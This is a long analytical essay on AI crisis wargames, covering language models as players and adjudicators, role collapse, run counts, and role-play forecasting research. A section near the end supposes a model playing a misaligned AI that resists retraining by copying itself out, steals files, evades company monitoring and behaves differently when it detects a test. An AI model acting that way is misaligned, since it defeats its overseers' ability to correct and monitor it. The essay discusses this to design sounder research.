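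A title or a degree doesn't guarantee a good portrayal, and in Kesten Green's studies expertise did not improve forecasts. Organisers could instead test candidates before casting them. For example, they could ask a dozen people to predict, with probabilities, what Beijing will do over the next six months about chip exports, AI rules and talks with Washington, then offer the China role to whoever did best. This test can't show how someone would play a leader in an unprecedented emergency, but it would identify candidates who are confident about China and usually wrong.

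## What changes when language models play the roles?

An organiser who can't recruit a former laboratory chief or a Chinese official can give the role to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A model is cheap, always available, and can play the same minister a thousand times. Organisers can therefore change one role at a time and count how often each ending occurs, which is rarely practical with people. But the counts show only how that model behaves, and there is little evidence that officials would behave the same way.

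### Casting by prompt

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe a fairly simple way to have language models play the roles. Their program, Snow Globe, comes from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. On each turn, the program sends a model the record of the game so far, a description of its character, and a question about what the character does in response. The model's answer is the character's move. The program leaves anything a character shouldn't know out of that character's record.

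The adjudicator can also be a model. It reads everyone's plans and writes an account of what happens over the next month or year. Important events in a crisis, such as riots or terrorist attacks, often happen without any leader ordering them. To get such events, Hogan and Brennen added "Include unexpected consequences" to the adjudicator's instructions. A person can take over any of these roles.

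Language models are attractive for studying roles because they play quickly. Snow Globe played a short exercise about an AI incident in under a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more. At that speed, the 180 or so runs needed to tell a 50 percent catastrophe rate from a 70 percent one would take less than three hours. An organiser could give each of four roles either a cautious or a reckless brief and play all 16 combinations 90 times each in about a day. A full AI crisis game would take longer, but 43 runs of Intelligence Rising with human players took almost four years. The organiser can also keep the scenario, the adjudicator and the other players the same throughout, whereas RAND changed Robot Insurgency between groups.

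A thousand runs would be enough to estimate a rate near 50 percent to within about three percentage points. But the estimate would apply only to one model with one set of prompts, much as if an organiser had the same person play a thousand times.

### Experts and older models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same crisis game with people and language models. The 214 human players, all national security experts, worked in 48 teams and played advisers to the US president. In the first move, a swarm of small Chinese militia vessels confronts an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo. Players had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

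The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. In each game, one model wrote the discussion among all six members of a team and then the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the instructions.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, if one group chose an action 50 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, an ordinary test would miss the difference nearly four times in ten. Still, GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, matched the experts on the fewest actions, so organisers can't assume that a more capable model will be a better substitute for people.

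All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. Among teams that tried to calm the crisis in the first move, 65 percent of the expert teams turned aggressive in the second, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The difference between the experts and GPT-4 is small enough to be due to chance.

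The simulated discussions were much less lifelike than the decisions. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". In a real cabinet, a lawyer who objects can hold up a strike, but these teams had no such member. Longer discussions also led to more aggressive choices.

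The researchers then changed the players' described backgrounds, such as their age, gender and profession, and found no significant effect on any action. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference either. Someone who had used these models to test whether generals and students play differently would have concluded that they don't, even if real generals and students do.

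### Goals and personalities

Hogan and Brennen found that changing the characters in Snow Globe had a large effect on how often war broke out. Models played the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which wanted the same province. A "dove" had to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" had to pursue the national interest even if that required starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs with two doves, four of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but the jump to 14 is too large for that.

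The Snow Globe researchers contrast their result with that of Lamparth and colleagues, but the two studies changed different things. Lamparth's "pacifist" describes a kind of person, while the prompt for Snow Globe's hawk sets a goal and permits war as a means to it. In a human game, the first change would mean casting different players, and the second would mean giving players different instructions. Older models may have followed explicit goals much more readily than they worked out how a certain kind of person would behave. The studies also differed in format, since Snow Globe gave each leader a separate prompt and had a model decide whether the leaders' plans led to war.

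Newer models also seem sensitive to goals. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The second version gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only in the third version, which gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

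In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne, recent language models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson report that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulations. According to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the models sent misleading signals and reasoned about what their opponents believed.

One explanation is the models' training text. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in an essay for War on the Rocks, argue that it contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the comparison with experts, made a similar complaint to Politico, according to The Decoder. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she said, referring to the Air Force chief who accused the SIGMA organisers of rigging their game.

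League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives cause the escalation, but they admit that a few runs of three versions can't establish this. Unlike Payne's players, theirs also began without set goals and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. Both explanations may be partly right, since a goal could make a model look for ways to win, and the violent ways it finds could come from its training text.

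An organiser could separate the effects of the two design differences by running four versions of the game, combining a set goal or no set goal with a menu of moves or free moves. Running each version 30 times would take only 120 games. If nuclear use were higher with the goal under both kinds of move, the goal would be the more likely cause. Testing the effect of the training text would be harder because it would require models that differ in little else.

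Details that should be irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt, can also change the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared how often nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose a nuclear launch when prompted in different languages. It tested each model on three scenarios in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination, for a total of 3,240 runs. The rest of the title, which recommends asking in Japanese, suggests that the models chose a launch less often in that language. An organiser who wrote the Chinese player's brief in Chinese for realism might therefore change how the model plays for reasons unrelated to China.

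### A very reasonable Russia

The prompt was also a likely source of the model's restraint in the Arctic game that the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University ran in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

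When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. An organiser testing an alliance's unity would want Red to create this kind of dilemma.

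Four outside specialists on Russia reviewed the model's play and found it too measured, with none of the sudden, disproportionate gestures they expected of the Kremlin. The model never made a nuclear threat. But its instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. NSI itself identifies this penalty, along with the model's training, as a probable cause of the restraint. The instructions also named Vladimir Putin's government as the most important influence, but didn't describe how Putin takes risks or reacts to humiliation. Because the instructions asked for a cautious bureaucracy, the game can't show whether the model could have played a reckless leader.

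The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland, and it cited a maritime safety treaty as the basis for a kind of zone the treaty doesn't provide for. Hogan and Brennen regard a model's tendency to invent things as essential to open-ended games, because these games depend on making up what happens next. Invention is easier to accept in a game about the fictional Azuristan than in one about a real country, where an invented gas contract could influence the other players' decisions.

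The game shows that a model playing Russia can keep experienced officers busy and divided. But no human team played Russia from the same starting position, so we don't know whether the model did this better or more realistically than a human player would have.

### Models as advisers

A model can also influence a role without playing it. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel held in April 2025. Six people worked together on a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant. They chose from six characters, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor, a Tactician focused on the short term and a Strategist focused on the long term.

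The assistants, which ran on GPT-4o, mostly stayed in character. When a player asked the Tactician about Ukraine, it covered short-term and long-term issues but steered the player towards Ukraine's immediate role. In a survey afterwards, three-quarters of respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so probably only four people answered and three agreed.

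Every player had an assistant and chose its character, so we can't tell whether the assistants improved the decisions. An aggressive player might choose the Aggressor, receive a list of military options and become even more aggressive. Assigning the characters at random and leaving some players without an assistant would separate the assistant's effect from the player's. AI crisis games may soon need this kind of test even when people play every role, because a player who consults a model during the negotiations brings its tendencies into the role.

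### Role collapse

An earlier rehearsal for the CIA game went less well. The organisers used Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on an ordinary computer, and were surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved, since they were meant to be personalised. In testing, the model often recommended diplomacy even when that didn't suit its character. GPT-3.5, a larger model, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

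When a model's own habits take over from its character's, rival ministers start to think and write alike. Researchers call this failure role collapse. It resembles mirror-imaging by human Red players, except that one model may play every role and make the same mistake in all of them. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists role collapse among five ways wargames with language models go wrong.

Training can make some roles especially hard for models to play. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. They warn that training models to be helpful, harmless and honest may weaken their portrayal of an adversary who lacks these traits. Models also tend to agree with their users, so a model playing Red may confirm the planners' assumptions when it is supposed to challenge those assumptions.

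An organiser could check for role collapse by removing the names from a transcript and asking readers to match each speech to its role. If they can't tell the Chinese minister from the head of the American company, the two roles were effectively the same. Using different models for different roles might help, although models trained on similar text may share many assumptions.

### When the player is also the adjudicator

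Matlin objects more broadly that in these games a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens next. Suppose a model overrates cyberattacks. When it plays China, it launches one in 80 percent of games, where an expert would do so in 40 percent. When it adjudicates, it lets 80 percent of attacks succeed, where an expert would allow 40 percent. Because the bias doubles both rates, China carries out a successful cyberattack in 64 percent of games when the model fills both roles, four times the 16 percent when experts do.

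A human adjudicator might have asked why the attack was so likely to work. When the same model plays both leader and adjudicator, the tendencies that led it to choose a move will probably also shape its ruling. Matlin and colleagues also think the risks compound when AI fills both roles, partly because people see less of what is going on. Even Snow Globe's three-word request for unexpected consequences could worsen a crisis if the model usually responds with an explosion. The adjudicator, as well as the leaders, may have contributed to the hawks' 14 wars.

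Separating the jobs doesn't guarantee fair rulings. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests models on a narrow task from a role-playing game, deciding whether a player's action needs a dice roll or succeeds automatically. Some requests use persuasive wording that shouldn't affect the ruling, and a model fails if the wording leads it to rule differently from a human. In an AI crisis game, an adjudicator with this weakness would favor a player who describes a theft eloquently over one who describes the same theft plainly.

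A program can limit the adjudicator's freedom. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) looked for corruption among models playing government institutions such as a treasury and a parliament. The adjudicator could only react to the players' actions and had no instructions favouring any outcome. A consent check stopped one player from forcing another to act, and a separate model scored the transcripts.

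Having a person adjudicate is safer but slower. Early wargames in a US Army War College course on China had strict rules and onerous adjudication, and according to War Room they produced mixed results. Nobody can rule on every move in a thousand games. As a compromise between speed and human judgement, an organiser could let the model make the rulings, have experts review a random sample, and discard the whole batch if they reject too many.

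The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment that put AI into every part of a wargame at once. Such an experiment can reveal practical problems in using AI, but a poor result could come from the player, the adjudicator or the scenario writer.

Matlin concludes that no game with language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. In the meantime, he would use open-ended games to test models that may influence real decisions. Requiring a safety case is sensible for a claim such as "China attacks in 64 percent of games", but it seems too strict for brainstorming. If a model suggests that an attacker could enter through a neglected supplier, an engineer can check the supplier without trusting the model.

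### How odd people are

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that models will ever replace the people in a matrix game, in which players argue why their actions should succeed. She argues that even a model that copied human decision-making well couldn't capture "how weird people are". Players arrive with grudges against the facilitator and favorites among the other players. They forget things, and they know much less than a model does. They also care whether their side survives, while a model tries to complete a task.

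An organiser can imitate some of this. She could delete random lines from a player's record to simulate forgetting, or add an old grudge to the prompt. But, as Cohen points out, it isn't clear what people forget or how much, so she would have to guess. A grudge she wrote herself also can't surprise her the way a real player's can.

Human players' quirks aren't always informative, however. If the person playing China dislikes the facilitator, that adds noise to the game, and observers learn nothing about Beijing from it. Cohen's argument is strongest when the players' quirks resemble those of the people they represent, as when a former minister forgets to read the second page of a briefing because she always relied on an aide to do it.

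A debrief loses much of its value when language models play the roles. *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026) describes the moment in a debrief when a human player hears her decision explained back to her and realises that she followed a logic she would never have admitted to. A model can also explain its decisions, but Matlin and colleagues warn that its stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In NSI's game, the model's explanations mostly described what a move achieved and seldom why the model had chosen it over another.

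Those who favour using models usually propose them as a supplement. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that the best players are often overbooked and that even one day of a general's time is hard to get. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargaming practitioner says models can play a "decent (not perfect)" Red team. He would run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions before the human game, then use that game for what still needs people. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), he lets AI draft rulings but has a person make the final decision.

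Using models to screen scenarios before human games mostly answers Cohen's objection to using them as substitutes for human players. But if organisers pick the scenario that produced the most varied endings with models, they may discard one that looks dull only because no model behaved strangely in it. Including a few of the dull scenarios in the human games would show how often that happens.

### A model in the AI's seat

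Panda and Reddie argue that when language models play wargames, the results are data about language models. That is a problem when a model plays a Chinese president, but it may be an advantage when a model plays the misaligned AI, because that role also represents an AI system, whose behaviour a human player would have to guess. Cohen cites OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face as a reason not to trust models as players, but a game with a misaligned AI role is meant to explore that kind of behaviour.

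Suppose the brief says that the player is an advanced AI that wants to avoid retraining, and the model copies itself to outside computers. A real system might do the same if given that prompt. But the model has learned from many stories about machines that escape, and it may be continuing one. The transcript would look the same either way, and it wouldn't show what a system would do if it had acquired such a goal in training rather than from a brief.

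Using language models as players can also make the risk of a takeover look too low. A model trained to be harmless may play a rogue AI timidly, apologising and accepting retraining, so a low takeover rate could be misleading. The model may also detect that the exercise is a test and play differently as a result. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) is about this kind of difference in judgments of war, and a game about a rogue AI looks even more like an alignment test.

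Separating these explanations requires evidence from outside the game. Researchers could give the same model ordinary office work, without assigning it a character, and have it come across a plan to retrain it. They could also rewrite the game so that the character is a human employee about to lose his job. If the model copied secret files in 60 percent of games as a rogue AI, 55 percent as the employee and 1 percent during ordinary work, most of the copying as a rogue AI would probably come from the drama of the role. The 1 percent would be better evidence about the model itself, provided the model hadn't recognised the office work as a test too.

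The game can still be useful without that evidence. If the model finds a way past a company's monitoring, the security team can try the same route on a copy of the real system.

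## Which findings carry over to real policy?

If players find a way past a company's monitoring, the company can test it on a real system. Claims that humans would lose control in half of all AI crises, or that a treaty would halve the risk, can't be tested this way. Before they can guide policy, someone has to rule out chance and then show that real governments and companies behave as the players did. Organisers of AI games have so far done neither, although studies of smaller conflicts suggest that role-play can sometimes predict real decisions well.

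### How many runs would it take?

Suppose humans lose half of all runs of a game, and an organiser thinks that a different brief for the company would cut their losses to a quarter. With the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop and 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of runs she needs of each version is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two loss rates and p is their average. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.25, the top of the fraction is about 3.6 and the bottom is 0.0625, so she needs about 58 runs of each version, or 116 in all. At Intelligence Rising's pace of 43 games in almost four years, the comparison would take about ten years. If its facilitators had split those games between two versions, they would have missed a real halving of losses about six times in ten.

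Smaller effects take many more runs to detect because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 50 to 37.5 percent would take about 246 runs of each version.

An organiser can get by with fewer runs if she measures an outcome that her change affects more directly. A new brief for the company might barely affect who wins but strongly affect whether the company shares a worrying memo. If the share of companies that hide the memo fell from 80 to 30 percent, about 15 runs with each brief would probably be enough to detect the drop.

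She can also study several choices at once. Before each run, she could toss a coin for each of four choices: whether the AI has a player, whether a founder or a former regulator plays the company, which of two briefs to use, and which of two adjudicators to use. After 116 runs, each option would have been used about 58 times, with the other choices roughly balanced across those runs. She could then estimate the average effect of each choice, but she would need about four times as many runs to find out whether one choice changes the effect of another, such as whether the adjudicator matters more when the AI has a player.

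Assigning roles at random also helps. Organisers often give people the roles they know best, and some let players choose, so bold people may end up running the companies. Drawing lots breaks the link between a player's traits and their role. If company players still take more risks than government players over many such games, the role or its brief is the likely cause. Some players may portray their randomly assigned roles poorly, but an organiser who worries about that can draw lots only among people who could plausibly play each role.

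Having the same people swap seats and replay the game tests more directly whether a trait such as the Chinese team's caution comes from the seat or from the people in it. Because players learn from the first run, half the groups should start in each arrangement, and the second run needs a new scenario with a similar structure. Replays can also reduce the number of runs needed to compare two versions of a brief. If two runs by the same group tend to have somewhat similar outcomes (a correlation of 0.3), about 44 groups playing both versions would be enough to detect the fall from 50 to 25 percent, or 88 runs instead of 116.

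When testing a brief, the organiser should change one sentence and keep everything else the same. Neither the other players nor the adjudicator should know which version is in use, because an adjudicator who knows might rule in favour of the result she expects.

None of this is new to wargaming. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a crisis game so that they could record the play, change a key variable and run it again. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) presents a crisis game as an example of "experimental wargaming".

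### Do people acting out a conflict predict its outcome?

Even a thousand well-designed runs would show only what players do. The best evidence on whether real parties do the same comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. They had people act out real conflicts and checked whether the players reached the same decision as the real parties. Armstrong suggested calling this method simulated interaction.

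In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), each player received one role, read about the conflict, and met in a group with one person for each role. Players wore badges with their characters' names. They could hold formal meetings, talk privately and improvise, as long as they stayed in character and true to the description. Most groups had an hour or less. At the end, each group matched its decision to one on a short list, and Green counted this as the group's forecast.

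Other students read about the same conflicts and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also e-mailed the material to 558 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and 21 of them sent back forecasts. Three years later, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three more conflicts. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts that involved interaction between the parties.

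| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand financial support from the government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants supermarkets to sell its appliances | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A phone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
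| Steel managers disagree about investing in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Game theorists did no better than students using their own judgement, and neither group did much better than guessing. The people acting out the conflicts, who were mostly students with no special knowledge of them, were right twice as often. The most common decision among the role-playing groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

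Other figures for the 2002 study are in circulation. Green originally reported average accuracy of 64 percent for role-play, 37 percent for game theorists and 28 percent for unaided students across six conflicts. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left out the conflict involving a drug company's board and the consumers of its drug because nobody played the consumers. The averages for the remaining five conflicts were 61, 28 and 27 percent. Green later counted one ambiguous answer as half right, which lowers the game theorists' average for those five conflicts to 26 percent.

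The drug case is the only one in which game theorists beat the role-players, by 84 to 76 percent. One case can't prove much, but it fits the idea that role-play helps mainly because players have to respond to live opponents.

Green also ran a small test of casting. In eight groups simulating the steel dispute, he cast self-described "natural leaders" as the chairman and people good with numbers as the finance director or chief planner. Five of those eight groups reached the real decision, as did five of nine groups whose members got their roles at random. In the nurses' dispute, two groups of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and managers, failed to reach an agreement in an hour and a half, although both then named the real outcome as the likely one. These samples are far too small to show that casting doesn't matter, but they do show that a method can work reasonably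 well without careful casting, at least in disputes whose roles most adults understand.

### Imagining the other side

People who can't arrange a game often try to put themselves in their opponent's place. Green and Armstrong (2009) tested this approach on nine conflicts in *Role thinking*. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they treated as experts, and 103 students of organisational behaviour to think about how each party would see the situation before predicting its decision. The naval students predicted 31 percent of the decisions correctly and the other students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent expected from guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

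Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, all relying on their own judgement, and found the experts little better. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

This is a problem for exercises in which a group of Americans discusses how Beijing would respond. Even if they think hard about China's interests, they may do little better than guess, probably because each side's decision depends on what the other has just said or done, and a person thinking alone has to imagine what both sides would say and do.

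Organisers also have to be willing to believe the results. In 1999 the New Zealand power company Contact Energy wanted to know how generators would behave in a newly divided electricity market, so its executives played the managers of the rival companies. They behaved so differently from what they thought sensible that they ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had harmed the company. This is one person's recollection, and companies whose role-plays turned out to be wrong have less reason to report them.

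### How far to trust these studies

The choice of conflicts is the most obvious weakness. Green used cases for which he could easily get information, and he says that he can't show they are representative. After the 2002 study, other researchers suggested that game theorists might do better on different kinds of conflict. Green therefore chose three new cases of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. Game theorists improved to 39 percent, but simulated interaction reached 63 percent on the same cases.

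Armstrong tested whether the original cases were unusually hard to judge, which would have exaggerated the advantage of simulated interaction. He found that its advantage over unaided judgement was about the same for easy and difficult conflicts. Its advantage over game theorists also remained when he removed any one conflict. These checks help, but the sample is still only eight conflicts, however many students acted them out. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight, which would happen by luck about once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. This is strong evidence for similar conflicts, but only weak evidence for a superpower crisis.

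Another problem is that, for all but two of the conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the outcome was known. The comparison between methods is still fair because every method used the same list, but in a live crisis, the list might not include the decision that is actually made. Even hindsight may not have prevented such gaps. Green asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, and in three of the eight cases, most of them thought that no option fully matched the real decision.

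It is also unclear how much game theory the game theorists used. Green found no sign that they had built formal models, so he tested their judgement more than game theory itself.

Finally, the evidence comes from very few researchers. Armstrong promoted role-play as a forecasting method, supplied much of the data for the 2002 study and wrote a favourable commentary on it. He recounts that, with the editor's permission, he told Green the journal would accept the paper as long as Green responded reasonably to reviewers. Armstrong was open about this, and he invited people who believe in game theory to repeat the work. In 2005, Green knew of no comparable tests except his own and Armstrong's. Before anyone relies on the 62 percent figure, a team with no stake in the method should test it on new conflicts.

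### Would it work for an AI crisis?

The conflicts Green studied had few parties, and most people can imagine what a nurse on strike or a worried manager wants. Each group faced a single decision with a few options, and the researchers could look up what had happened. Some disputes about AI are similar. If a government and an AI company disagree about the terms of a contract, students could play both sides, and within months anyone could check whether the company gave way.

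A full AI crisis game is very different. It may have only four teams, but few players know how the head of an AI laboratory thinks, and nobody knows how a misaligned superintelligence would think. Players can try almost anything, so there is no short list of possible actions. No AI takeover has happened, so the endings can't be compared with a real one.

A long game also depends on many decisions. If players had a 62 percent chance of matching the real parties at each of five decisions, they would match all five only 9 percent of the time. Running many groups and taking the most common choice at each step might raise accuracy per step to the seven in eight that Green achieved. All five choices would then be right about half the time, but only if simulated interaction worked as well for AI as for nurses.

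Researchers could test whether the findings carry over by using AI disputes that are still open, such as a contract negotiation, a merger under review or talks over a safety rule. They would publish the list of options and the groups' decisions for each dispute before the real parties decided. With one forecast from each method per dispute, about 40 disputes would be enough to distinguish a method that is right 62 percent of the time from one that is right 31 percent of the time. Old disputes are less suitable because players may remember how they ended. Green excluded anyone who correctly identified a case, but a famous quarrel between an AI company and the Pentagon is much harder to disguise than a pay dispute at a student association.

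### The games and the events of 2026

In 2024, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising described patterns that recurred in their games, so later events can serve as a rough check on those patterns. Three events from 2026 are particularly relevant, and all involve the US government or the AI company Anthropic.

The facilitators often saw American companies and the US government clash over autonomous weapons. In quite a few games, the companies agreed to develop them in exchange for resources or favourable policy. In a real dispute, Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals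 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), reports that a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

The clash between the company and the government fits the games well, but the games usually ended in a bargain, whereas this company held out and the government punished it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention that company teams sometimes turned the government down, so either a deal or a refusal would have matched something in their account. Their recurring patterns do not include blacklisting a supplier or a conflict between courts. The clash was not hard to foresee, because Google employees had protested against a Pentagon AI project in 2018, before the first structured version of the game existed.

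In the games, governments were usually reactive and slow. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order came three days after Anthropic had launched a powerful new model for general use, so it looks reactive but was not slow.

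The order is also relevant to a less prominent finding, that American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a law that can give federal agencies control over a company's operations for national security. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that companies avoided such drastic action because they had become so rich and influential by the later rounds. That explanation looks weaker after June, when the government used another legal tool on a leading company. But a withdrawal of less than three weeks is much milder than a takeover, so the finding could still hold.

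In the games, no team ever delayed its most advanced system over imminent safety concerns. In April, however, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, as Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The finding from the games covers only systems that would change society as deeply as farming did, and Mythos Preview doesn't clearly meet that standard. Its restricted release therefore contradicts the broader claim that AI companies never slow a release for safety, but not the finding itself.

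Anthropic also had an option between releasing the model to everyone and keeping it to itself. In June 2026 it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A game that lets players choose only between deploying and delaying will miss that kind of compromise.

### Why vague patterns fit so easily

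The facilitators report that at least one team championed AI safety in almost every game, perhaps out of conviction or as a cynical way to gain influence. Both people who admire Anthropic's caution in April and people who think it was marketing can cite this pattern.

If a list of loosely worded patterns is long enough, at least one will almost certainly seem to fit any given news story. The facilitators list 12 groups of patterns. If each group had a 30 percent chance of seeming to fit a given story, 99 percent of stories would seem to fit at least one. Even if more precise wording cut that chance to 5 percent, nearly half of all stories would still seem to fit at least one. Three events involving one country also have no bearing on most of the patterns, including those about Chinese companies, broken treaties and attacks by the country that is losing the race.

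A match between a game's prediction and real events means more if the prediction was specific and other people would have expected something else. The prediction that companies and governments will clash over autonomous weapons is neither specific nor surprising. A better prediction would name a date and a choice, such as whether a company that refuses a military contract will get a compromise, lose the contract or face a penalty within a year. An organiser could collect predictions from game players and from similar people who only read the briefing, then compare the two groups' accuracy.

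Sometimes an accurate detail in a game comes from its designers rather than from play. In 2019 the creators of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to jolt the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. The designers deserve some credit for that, but no player's decision produced the pace, so its accuracy is no reason to trust what the players did.

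### An old argument at RAND

People have argued for more than 60 years about what crisis games can teach. In 1964 Robert Levine, the economist Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated the question in drafts they circulated inside RAND. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and republished the exchange.

In Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), *Crisis games 27 years later*, Levine worries that people who have played through one plausible scenario will start to think it is probable, because they never experience the alternatives. He also points out that games combine an invented history with stand-ins who differ from the real leaders, so even the ideas they produce may be skewed. He expects readers to treat a game's result as a confirmed conclusion if the wording allows it.

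Schelling's defence rests on a strict definition of a game, which requires at least two groups that make decisions separately, without access to each other's plans or information. Only then can they misread each other, bluff, make threats and wonder what the other side has already done. RAND's current exercises about AI emergencies do not meet that definition, because they involve a single American cabinet around one table.

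He compares a planner to an artist who has hidden a face in a drawing. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find because she can't stop seeing it, so she has to show the drawing to someone else. A company that designs a safety test has the same trouble judging whether a loophole is obvious.

Schelling argued in a 1987 essay, which *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length, that no matter how clever a person is, she can't list the things that would never occur to her. An opponent in a game may do one of those things.

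This is a convincing argument for involving other people, but less clearly one for using a game. A sharp outsider who reads the plan might notice the same loophole in an afternoon. A game has the advantage when the surprise comes from a reaction, as when one side mistakes a defensive move for preparation for an attack. A useful test would be to have one group play through an AI safety plan as a game and another criticise the same plan as a document, with equal time, and count the real flaws each group finds.

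Jones argues more modestly that designers can start from current news and add future equipment. He considers the result far from perfect, but better than some other ways to prepare, such as refighting the last war.

Levine and Schelling can both be right, because Schelling is mostly defending the discovery of ideas and Levine is mostly worried about how people use them afterwards. A player may discover a real danger, and readers may then greatly overestimate how likely it is. People can also give a game's findings too little weight. Armstrong's handbook chapter *Role Playing* (2001) counts the Pentagon's Vietnam games as a forecasting success, yet the government went ahead with the limited bombing that had failed in the games.

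### Which claims carry over best?

Claims that something can happen carry over most easily, because a single run may be enough to show it. Armstrong describes a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and its publisher. People using their own judgement put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12 percent, while 42 percent of role-plays ended in cancellation. Agreement was the more common result in the role-plays, but the real parties cancelled. Someone who treated the role-plays as a warning would have been better prepared than someone who looked only at the most common result.

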